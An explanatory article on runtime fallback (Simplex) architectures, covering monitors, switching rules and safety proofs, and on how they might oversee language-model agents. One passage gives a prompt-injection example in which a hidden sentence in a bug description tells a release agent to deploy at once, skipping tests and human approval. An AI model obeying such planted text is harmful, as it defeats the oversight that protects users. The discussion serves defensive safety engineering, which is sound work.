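# Runtime fallback architectures for AI agents: monitors, safe fallbacks and switching

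## What is a runtime fallback architecture?

A runtime fallback architecture is a way of using a system that performs well but nobody has been able to prove safe. A monitor checks the system as it runs. When the system is about to leave the conditions in which there is evidence that it behaves acceptably, control passes to something simpler and better understood. Control engineers have used this design since the 1990s, under the names Simplex and runtime assurance. In 2026, several research groups proposed it for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

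NASA used a simple version of this design on an F/A-18 fighter jet between September and November 2010. Test pilots flew the aircraft under an experimental control law (the software that turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces). The experimental law ran on a research processor, while the aircraft's ordinary production law stayed in the standard flight computers, ready to take over. Miller describes three modes in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*. In the disengaged and armed modes, the production law flew the aircraft, and engineers could watch what the experimental law was computing. The experimental law controlled the aircraft only in the engaged mode. The pilot could end that mode at any time with the autopilot disengage switch, and the research system also restricted the flight conditions in which the experimental law could stay engaged. The project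 went from preliminary design review to first flight in a little over four months, with just under one month of verification and validation. Miller partly credits this arrangement for the speed.

*Initial Flight Test of the Production Support Flight Control Computers* (Carter and Stephenson, 1999) describes the switching logic of an earlier F/A-18 research system at the same NASA centre. In the test flights, in spring 1998, the research processor held only a copy of the standard control law, because the purpose was to test the system itself. The software checked six quantities, including altitude, bank angle, yaw rate and vertical acceleration. All six had to meet preset requirements before the pilot could engage the research control law, and the system disengaged automatically if any of them later crossed its limit. The engineers set the permitted region by assuming the worst case, a bug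 that drives every control surface to full deflection as fast as the surface can move. The structural limit was 6 g, but they set the system to disengage at 4 g because the load could keep rising after a fault. The standard processor and the software linking it to the research processor had been tested to flight-critical standards, but the research software had not, and did not need to be while it operated inside the restricted region.

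### The parts and the switching rule

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) defines the general scheme. An advanced controller, designed for performance such as manoeuvrability or fuel economy, runs the machine in normal conditions. A baseline controller is certified in advance to keep the machine inside a prescribed safety region. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller if the machine could leave the region before the next update.

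Names for these parts vary. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, calls the simple part the fallback, which is a convenient name for whatever takes over, whether a controller, a plain stop or a person. The monitor judges whether to intervene. The switching rule sets when control passes to the fallback and when it returns. The return is easy to forget, and systems handle it differently. On the F/A-18, the pilot decided whether to engage the research law. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for neural networks that steer robots, in which the monitor automatically reconnects the network once conditions look safe again. The paper adds that engineers have to work out the rule afresh for each system.

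| Part | Phan and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues | NASA F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, unverified part | Advanced controller | High-performance controller | Research control law |
| Monitor | Decision module | Safety monitor | Automatic limit checks, plus the pilot |
| Fallback | Baseline controller | Safe controller | Production control law |

The system's safety depends on the fallback being able to keep the machine out of trouble from whatever state it inherits, regardless of how the capable part works inside. The capable part need not even be software. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,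 2022) describes this as a case of the same architecture, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine and has to be safe even when they press the button unwisely.

The main attraction for anyone who works with AI is that the safety mechanism doesn't depend on how the capable part works internally. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the mechanism gets no harder as the capable part grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they replace that part. They also warn against reading too much into this, because the mechanism is meant to raise confidence in a system, and people must already have some confidence in the capable part.

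### From factory upgrades to runtime assurance

Simplex was first developed to solve a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a factory whose research department had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The software change was small, but the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars. The line manager did not want to risk another attempt.

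Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running the same software on several machines and taking the majority's output. This guards against a broken machine but not against a software bug, because every copy has the same one. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the machines has no effect because the others outvote them, while upgrading a majority allows a bug in the new software to bring down the system. Sha and colleagues instead allowed two controllers to give different outputs as long as both satisfied the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. A new controller could then be put into use with a trusted one as backup. To demonstrate this, they set up a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite the control software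 while it ran, even if they introduced bugs.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gave the principle its slogan. The paper questioned the widespread belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, and examined how reliability depends on complexity and on the effort available for development. Sha later explained the slogan with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and have a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast one inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper then checks whether the result is in order, which takes little time. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

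Commands to a moving machine are harder to check than the output of a sorting program, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller can stabilise. If so, the system accepts the command even though it may be wrong, and otherwise rejects it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Some of an AI agent's work is like sorting, in that someone can check the result before using it, but much of it is like flying, where that may not be possible.

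Later authors used the name *runtime assurance* for Simplex and related architectures. *Safety filter* means nearly the same thing but emphasises where the mechanism sits. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a filter on the capable controller's output that changes commands only when safety requires it. *Shield* comes from reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and reward, where a shield blocks or corrects unsafe actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes switching, which takes control away from the capable part altogether, from shielding, which leaves it in charge but rejects or modifies single actions. A system can do both, shielding against small violations and switching when the assumptions behind the whole operation have failed.

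*Guardrail* is the term used most often with language models, and it is also the loosest. It covers external mechanisms that enforce safe behaviour at runtime, but it often means a filter on a model's input and output text. Such a filter is a monitor with the crudest possible fallback, which is to block the text. Whether blocking is enough depends on what the agent was already doing.

### Language-model agents

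A language model generates text from the text it is given, a small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece. The text it works from, called its context, consists of the instructions, the conversation and the record of the task so far. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop inside ordinary software called a host. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. The host executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model generates its next step from the longer text. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent's plans now influence the world and, through it, the agent's own later observations.

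*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical case. An agent releases software by planning a patch, running the tests and a security scan, getting a person's approval and deploying. Someone has hidden a sentence in the bug description telling the agent to deploy immediately. If nothing outside the model checks the order of steps, the decision to deploy depends entirely on the model, which the hidden sentence is meant to manipulate, and the release cannot be recalled once it is live.

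Agents are harder to verify beforehand than production control laws. In conventional safety-critical software, explicit rules determine which step may follow which, and engineers can analyse those rules. An agent's order of steps instead emerges from text generation, as Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observe in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, and the context may be the only record of the task's progress. That context can contain nearly anything, including text by strangers. Testing covers some of the possibilities, but Bensalem and colleagues argue that the ways an agent can fail are open-ended, so no one can list them at design time and tests alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical use demands. Zheng and colleagues call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote" and add that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to write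 down the property to verify.

An agent's model can only request actions, which the host software then carries out. This suits a fallback architecture very well, because every tool call passes through ordinary software that can delay or refuse it, and a monitor can be placed there. Developers already do this. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews actions before they run.

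### The validated envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Similarly, a system's validated envelope is the set of situations and actions for which there is evidence that it behaves acceptably. For the research computer in the 1998 flights, the envelope was a region on a chart of altitude against speed, with a ceiling of 32,500 feet, along with the acceleration limit. A system might still work well outside its validated envelope, but there is no evidence that it does, so the monitor's task is to keep the capable part from acting there.

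Designers of autonomous vehicles have a similar notion, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is certified to operate. Bensalem and colleagues extend it to agents. Their version includes physical layout, sensor visibility and time of day, as well as who has authorised what and which social restrictions apply. Their example is a care robot, directed by a language model, that is told to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to another is dim, which is still within the domain if the robot stays below a speed limit. The envelope limits actions as well as places, and it can shrink as conditions worsen.

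A monitor for the care robot can still measure its speed and its distance from the walls. The release agent works with a repository, a set of permissions and several pages of text, and it is much less obvious what a monitor should measure to tell how close the agent is to unsafe behavior.

### Simplex for agents

Researchers are still developing Simplex in its original field; *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, extends it to perception in autonomous systems. Proposals to apply Simplex to language models differ in how much of the original design they would keep. Zheng and colleagues stay closest to it, proposing Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that contain large AI models. They describe this as separating capability from authority, because the model proposes actions but has the power to act only while the monitored conditions hold. The classical fallbacks remain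 available for these machines, since a car can brake and a drone can hover.

Claims about agents that act only on software are more guarded. Yu and colleagues propose "Simplex-style Safety Interceptors" for agents that call tools, but say that how to adapt system-safety ideas to language-driven controllers "remains an open question". They reason that an agent's failures come from lapses in probabilistic reasoning, whereas the older methods dealt with broken hardware and explicit logic errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to changes that an agent proposes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate can strictly enforce the procedure for admitting a change, but the judgement that the change is sensible remains probabilistic and depends on calibration. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models' advice in industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted proposer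 and an independent evaluator but disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified architecture.

The separation therefore transfers easily, but the guarantee that Simplex was built to provide may not. The central question about fallback architectures for agents is whether the guarantee can transfer and, if it can't, what is left of the design. On the F/A-18, six measured quantities determined when the computer disengaged, and a proven control law was ready to fly the aircraft. For the release agent, someone has to define what leaving the envelope means, the alarm has to come before the deployment, and whatever takes over has to handle a half-finished release sensibly.

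## Why does switching to a simple controller keep a machine safe?

Simplex keeps a machine safe by switching while the fallback can still prevent a failure. Most machines have momentum, so waiting until something has gone wrong would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the requirement not to touch the wall, but nobody can prevent the crash. The classical theory defines exactly how early the switch has to come, and proves that a machine that always switches that early never fails.

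### Failure states and recoverable states

A machine's state is whatever determines what it can do next, such as a car's position and speed. The failure set contains the states the machine must never enter, which for the car are all those in which it has reached the wall. Avoiding failure states one step at a time isn't enough because, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, a machine that hasn't failed may already be unable to avoid failure, like the car two feet from the wall.

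The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would keep the machine out of the failure set forever. Engineers can't simulate forever, so they use a definition they can check. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the fallback avoids failure for a fixed period and, by the end of it, brings the machine into a region where it can remain safely forever. A car can do this by standing still. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can circle in clear airspace and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit.

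The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. A car 30 metres from an obstacle may be going too fast to stop but still be able to swerve. If its fallback can only brake, that state is not recoverable. The largest recoverable set any fallback could achieve, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some series of commands avoids failure. Computing it is impractical for most complicated machines, so engineers usually settle for the smaller recoverable set of a particular fallback.

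Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to find out whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can work out the whole region of recoverable states in advance and store it, which leaves little to compute while the machine is running. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from that state and see whether it succeeds. Auto GCAS, the automatic system that rescued the F-16 pilot over Arizona, uses simulation. It predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

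### The switching rule and the proof

Suppose a monitor checks the machine at regular intervals. At each check, it computes every state the machine could reach up to the next check, whatever commands the advanced controller gave. If all of these states are recoverable, the advanced controller stays in control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The proof that this works is by induction. It shows that the machine is in a recoverable state at the start, and that if it is in one at any check, it will also be in one at the next. It relies on two facts about the recoverable set:

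- No recoverable state is a failure state, because no fallback can prevent a failure that has already happened.
- If the fallback runs from a recoverable state, every state it passes through is recoverable too. From any point along the way, the fallback only has to carry on as it was, and that run never reaches failure.

Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state at some check. If the advanced controller keeps control, the rule ensures that every state up to the next check is recoverable, so the machine can't fail before then and is still recoverable when the check comes. If the fallback takes over, the second fact gives the same result. A machine that starts in a recoverable state is therefore in one at every check, and it never enters the failure set.

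The advanced controller's inner workings don't matter to this argument, because the only thing we need to know about that controller is which states it could bring about. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the idea to AI systems that interact with people, notes that the theorem also holds for any fallback, provided the monitor can accurately predict whether that fallback will succeed.

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm a general version of the argument. Engineers must still prove three things about their own system. The system must start safely. While the monitor is sampling the advanced controller, that controller must stay safe and must meet a stated handover condition whenever the monitor's test fails.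 The fallback must stay safe for as long as it runs, starting from any state that meets the handover condition. These correspond to the start of the induction and its two cases. Slagel and colleagues tried the method on a car approaching a wall and assumed only that the advanced controller's acceleration was limited. Their handover condition was that the car had covered at most half the permitted distance and was slow enough to stop within the other half.

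The safety proof would also hold if the fallback were always in control. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) make this point in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* and compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. If the instructor never let the student drive, the car would be safe but the student wouldn't learn. The difficulty is to leave the advanced controller in charge for as long as possible while still switching early enough for the fallback to keep the machine safe.

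### A worked example

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, which here is 400/10, or 40 metres.

Letting the advanced controller drive whenever the lorry is more than 40 metres away is unsafe, because the car can get too close to stop before the monitor checks again. Suppose the gap is 40.5 metres, so the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge, and it accelerates as hard as it can. By the next check the car has covered 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 m/s. It now needs 40.8 metres to stop but has only 38.5. The fallback brakes fully, but the car still hits the lorry at nearly 5 m/s.

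The correct rule has to allow for what could happen before the next check. Write v for the speed, a for the greatest acceleration, t for the time between checks and b for the braking rate. The advanced controller may keep control only if the gap is at least

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then. The total is 2.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 metres. If the gap is 45 metres, the monitor approves. Even if the advanced controller then accelerates fully, the gap at the next check is 43.0 metres and the car is moving at 20.2 m/s. At that speed the rule requires 43.6 metres, so the fallback takes over, and the car stops with about 2 metres to spare.

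The margin of 2.8 metres is needed because the monitor checks only at intervals and has no information about the advanced controller. If the monitor checked only once a second, the required gap would grow to 69.4 metres. If it received the next command before the car carried it out, it could sometimes allow a smaller gap. For example, a command to hold the speed steady would require only 42.0 metres.

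The example is a simple case of a rule proposed for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe following distance by assuming that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can during its response time and only then brakes, while the car in front may brake at up to a stated maximum. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) sets out the proof, which mainly involves identifying that worst case and adding up the distances, but is harder to automate than it looks. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), the software could in principle have completed its part of the proof automatically, but the formulas were too complicated for it to finish in a reasonable time, so the researchers had to break the problem down by hand.

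Switching early is safe but annoying, so engineers also want to know how late the switch can happen. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

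### Black-Box Simplex

The classical design requires engineers to prove, before the machine runs, that the fallback works from every state in which it might have to take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says that a direct method for doing this exists only for machines with linear equations of motion and linear limits, so its design drops the requirement. The fallback can be unverified and even wrong, because the monitor checks each plan the fallback produces and always keeps the last good one.

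Each cycle has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller writes a plan that begins with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine would stay within its limits at every step and would go on doing so if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. If the monitor rejects the plan, the old one stays.
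4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the plan.
5. The machine moves, and the cycle starts again.

A typical plan for the car would be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a standstill and stay there. If the monitor accepts this plan, the car accelerates, and the stored plan is now to brake and stay stopped. If the next proposal is dangerous, the car follows the stored plan.

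The proof is another induction, this time about the stored plan. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses the same kind of induction for a different filter. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, add that one safe plan for the starting state should be much easier to find than a controller that works from every state. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and follows the stored plan, which is also safe, but the machine would perform badly if this happened often.

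A monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved another, which they call transparency. Under this second theorem, the monitor never overrides the advanced controller if three things are true: the advanced controller only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback controller therefore reduces performance but not safety.

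Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback controller at one point produced a plan in which two paths crossed, so the monitor rejected it and used the stored plan. With twelve robots, the monitor overrode the advanced controller ten times. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

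The other simulations had groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle, where they would have collided. The fallback controller used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft, and it was unreliable with more. When it was used alone with three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the original system caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. Both systems kept four aircraft safe, but the original pushed them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex left them much closer to their intended paths.

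Sheikhi and colleagues later repeated the robot experiment 20 times for each group size, and the results suggest that the successful run with twelve robots was lucky. In groups of twelve, only about 8% of the robots reached their targets on average, and in groups of thirteen or more, none did. A single conflict switched the whole group to the fallback, which drove the robots outwards. The advanced controller then took over again until another conflict switched the group back to the fallback. The researchers fixed much of this by switching only as many robots as necessary. About 94% of the robots then arrived in groups of thirteen, and 59% in groups of sixteen. The safety theorem applies to both versions, so it doesn't guarantee that the robots will ever finish the task.

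### Switching or adjusting

A hard switch replaces the advanced controller's command entirely. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can be abrupt for passengers, and that switching back and forth rapidly can wear out machinery. A filter instead finds the command closest to the one requested that still keeps the machine in a safe region.

The car example shows how a filter differs from a hard switch. Let h be the spare distance, which is the gap to the lorry minus the car's stopping distance. A common form of filter, called a control barrier function, limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as h gets smaller. Suppose h may shrink each second by no more than its current value. At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the spare distance is 20 metres, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. With a gap of 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and with a gap of 40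 metres it must brake fully. The hard switch would do nothing until the gap fell below 42.8 metres and would then brake fully at once. The filter starts braking earlier and more gently, and how much earlier depends on the limit the engineers choose.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports flight tests of a related design on a modified F-16. The filter mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share is zero in ordinary flight and rises to 100% as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. It needed a mathematical model of the aircraft, a formula for the safety requirement and a backup manoeuvre that works from a small set of starting states. A gradual filter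 therefore makes much the same assumptions as a hard switch.

Both approaches can also be too cautious, because they usually test whether the fallback would succeed and not whether the advanced controller would have kept the machine safe. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common weakness of such filters. For example, a filter that requires a car to be able to brake safely right after the next check would never let it cross a railway, since it might have to stop on the rails. Kim and colleagues describe a method called gatekeeper that looks for a later moment to switch, so it could approve a plan to drive across and brake on the far side. This requires predicting what the advanced controller will do before the switch.

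A filter can adjust a command only if there are other commands close to it. For example, it can halve an acceleration, but a request to delete a database can't be adjusted this way. For many of a language-model agent's actions, the realistic choices are to allow the action, refuse it or replace it with a different one.

### What the proof requires

The proof holds for any machine that starts in a recoverable state and meets six conditions.

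1. *A known failure set.* Someone has to specify which states count as failure, and anything left out has no protection. Hobbs and colleagues observe that engineers can rarely write down every constraint in one place. For Auto GCAS, they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not start a recovery while the aircraft is landing or refuelling in the air, for instance, because the manoeuvre itself could then cause an accident.

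2. *An observable state.* The monitor has to know what state the machine is in, or at least how wrong its estimate could be. If the navigation unit of an F-16 failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does not activate if a subsystem that it relies on has failed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, adds that the estimates have to be fresh.

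3. *Bounded dynamics.* There has to be a known limit to how much the machine and its surroundings can change between checks, and the model used to predict the fallback has to be accurate enough. If a wet road reduced the example car's braking to 4 m/s², the 42.8-metre rule would no longer protect it. In the worst case, it would hit the lorry at about 9 m/s. Other drivers have to be predictable as well. Musau and colleagues, who ran Simplex on one-tenth-scale racing cars, assumed that an opponent would keep its speed and direction for the short period that the monitor looks ahead.

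4. *A fallback that works from every recoverable state.* In the classical design, engineers prove this beforehand. Black-Box Simplex needs only a plan that works from the present state, but it must have such a plan at every moment, including the first.

5. *A correct monitor that cannot be bypassed.* The monitor must never approve a step that could leave the recoverable set, and every command has to pass through it. False alarms don't affect the proof, but they can lead people to remove the monitor. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so. The monitor is also an additional piece of software that can fail or come under attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

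6. *Enough time.* The monitor has to sense the danger, finish its calculation and hand over control before the machine leaves the recoverable set. Slagel and colleagues discovered the longest permissible interval between checks for their car only while working through the proof. In the F-16 simulations, the laptop could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, a minute of flight would take it about 16 seconds, and the controllers chose a new course every two seconds.

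## What would a validated envelope be for a language-model agent?

The Simplex proof requires a known failure set and a state the monitor can observe. For a car, position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle provide most of this if the weather and road are as expected. An agent that edits files, sends mail and spends money also has a state, but it has no obvious equivalent of distance to an obstacle, and whether its next action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant.

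### The operational design domain

The car industry's version of an envelope is the operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines by the conditions that engineers designed the system for. These can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

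Designing a car for certain conditions doesn't prove that it is safe in them. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should therefore show that the car drives safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they don't have enough evidence, they may have to restrict the conditions further.

A domain can also be unlimited. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, this is true of a level 5 system, which can drive anywhere. A general-purpose AI assistant is closer to this system than to the daylight vehicle. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that general models have too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate their risks properly without a defined envelope. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft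 design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

### What the host can record

In some ways an agent is easier to observe than a car. The host executes every tool call, so it can identify exactly which file a call would delete or how much money it would send. The difficulty is deciding whether the user would want that action.

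| Action | What the host can record | What it can't look up |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Path, owner, version, age | Whether the user meant this file |
| Send mail | Recipients, attachments, sender's permissions | Whether the user wants these people to read it |
| Spend money | Balance, price, payee, spending limit | Whether the user's consent covers this purchase |

In an example from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy some project notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old and merging the rest. The host records a timestamp, the content and the owner for each file. The agent first proposes deleting a 52-day-old meeting note that belongs to the user. It then mistakes a team's design document in a shared folder for a draft and proposes deleting it, but the host blocks the deletion.

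The host can check a file's age, owner and folder, but no field records whether the file is a draft. A rule against deleting shared files would protect the design document, but not the user's only copy of important notes if they were old and in a private folder. Rules like this approximate what the user meant, and they work only for cases that someone has anticipated.

Developers could instead describe the limits in the agent's instructions, but this doesn't enforce them, so the host still has to block actions that exceed them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid order to a broker.

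### Three stages of information

Bensalem and colleagues approach the problem by asking when the information needed for each safety check becomes available. Besides visiting its three rooms, their care robot has to check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The checks happen in three stages:

1. *Before the robot observes the world.* The system has the caregiver's instruction, the policies and the caregiver's role. It can already reject a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours or takes the robot's cameras through a bathroom.
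2. *After it observes the world but before it moves.* The system can now tell whether the surroundings are within the operational design domain. This is when it removes the closed room from the plan.
3. *While it moves.* A resident steps into the corridor, so the robot stops. During the handover of a drink, a controller limits the force of its arm. In another room someone has moved the furniture, so the robot reports the new layout and the system makes a new plan.

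Bensalem and colleagues assign each stage to a separate layer, with a contract that states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan follows that person's intent and the rules. The operational layer assumes that the plan does so, and guarantees that the robot stays within its domain. The functional layer assumes that the robot is within its domain, and guarantees that it doesn't hit anyone or push too hard.

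The operational layer also sets what Bensalem and colleagues call the autonomy envelope, which consists of the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how far the agent may go before it reaches a checkpoint. The layer has to tighten the envelope when conditions get worse. For the software-release agent described earlier, the envelope might allow twenty steps without approval, in which the agent could read the repository and run tests but not deploy anything. The host could enforce these limits without understanding the bug description, which makes the autonomy envelope the easiest part of the proposal to apply to agents that work on computers.

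### The combined guarantee

Suppose the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The system is safe only if all of them hold. The probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the three failure probabilities, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

Pr(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer holds with probability 0.99, the system is safe with probability at least 0.97. If each holds with probability 0.90, the lower bound drops to 0.70. Both bounds hold whether or not the failures are related.

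The floor is exact when no two layers ever fail together. If three layers each worked with probability 0.90 and always failed together, the system would be safe 90% of the time. If their failures were independent, it would be safe about 73% of the time. For given individual failure rates, this system is therefore safer when failures coincide. The reverse is true of two monitors that back each other up, because danger gets through only when both fail.

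The system cannot be safer than its weakest layer. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the care robot, which give a floor of 0.77. If worse sensors lowered the 0.90 to 0.75, the floor would fall to 0.62. Improving the other two layers to 0.99 would raise it only to 0.73.

The paper's simple floor is correct, but its second, supposedly higher floor is a mistake. The second formula adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together but doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail at once, so it gives a ceiling. On the paper's own figures, it comes to 0.830, while the exact probability is 0.826.

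Even a correct floor of 0.97 is a much weaker guarantee than Simplex's, which is that the machine never fails as long as the proof's conditions hold. An agent with an independent 3% chance of failing at each task would have only about a 5% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

### Does safety require three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer can certify all three kinds of safety. Two runs can have the same instruction and the same plan, but with a room closed in only one of them. A check made before the robot observes the world must give the same result for both runs, so it gets one of them wrong. Two runs in identical surroundings can also turn out differently, for instance because the robot moves slightly differently in one of them and hits something. The argument requires only that such differences sometimes occur, which they surely do.

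This shows that a system needs to check at different times, but not that it needs three separate components. A single program could check the plan, then the surroundings, then the movement. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program is really a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, and that auditors could not test its parts separately. The point about auditing is a good one, but if every program that performs all the checks counts as having three layers, the claim that three layers are necessary is close to true by definition.

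The argument also fits robots better than software agents. A controller can correct a robot's arm as it moves, but a payment may take effect as soon as the host sends it. For an agent that makes payments, the useful check is the one just before each call, and the host has to repeat it throughout the task. Bensalem and colleagues also insist on checking the whole plan before any action because, they argue, physical actions generally can't be reversed in time. Checking the whole plan is less important for an agent that only edits files with a saved history.

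The proof's most doubtful assumption is that, before the agent observes anything, the user layer can determine whether a plan is what the user wanted. Someone who asks an agent to delete old drafts may not have thought about the shared folder, and the question of whether the request covers the team's design document arises only once the agent has found the document. The architecture lets later layers send such a problem back to the user, which is sensible here, but needing to do so means that nobody could have fully certified the plan at the first stage.

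Bensalem and colleagues consider several alternatives to their view. One is to train the model to behave safely and do without the layers. They see training as complementary, and think training alone is unlikely to satisfy certification requirements. Another is to insist on yes-or-no guarantees. They would prefer these where possible, but argue that the randomness of language models and the uncertainty of sensors rule them out for the system as a whole.

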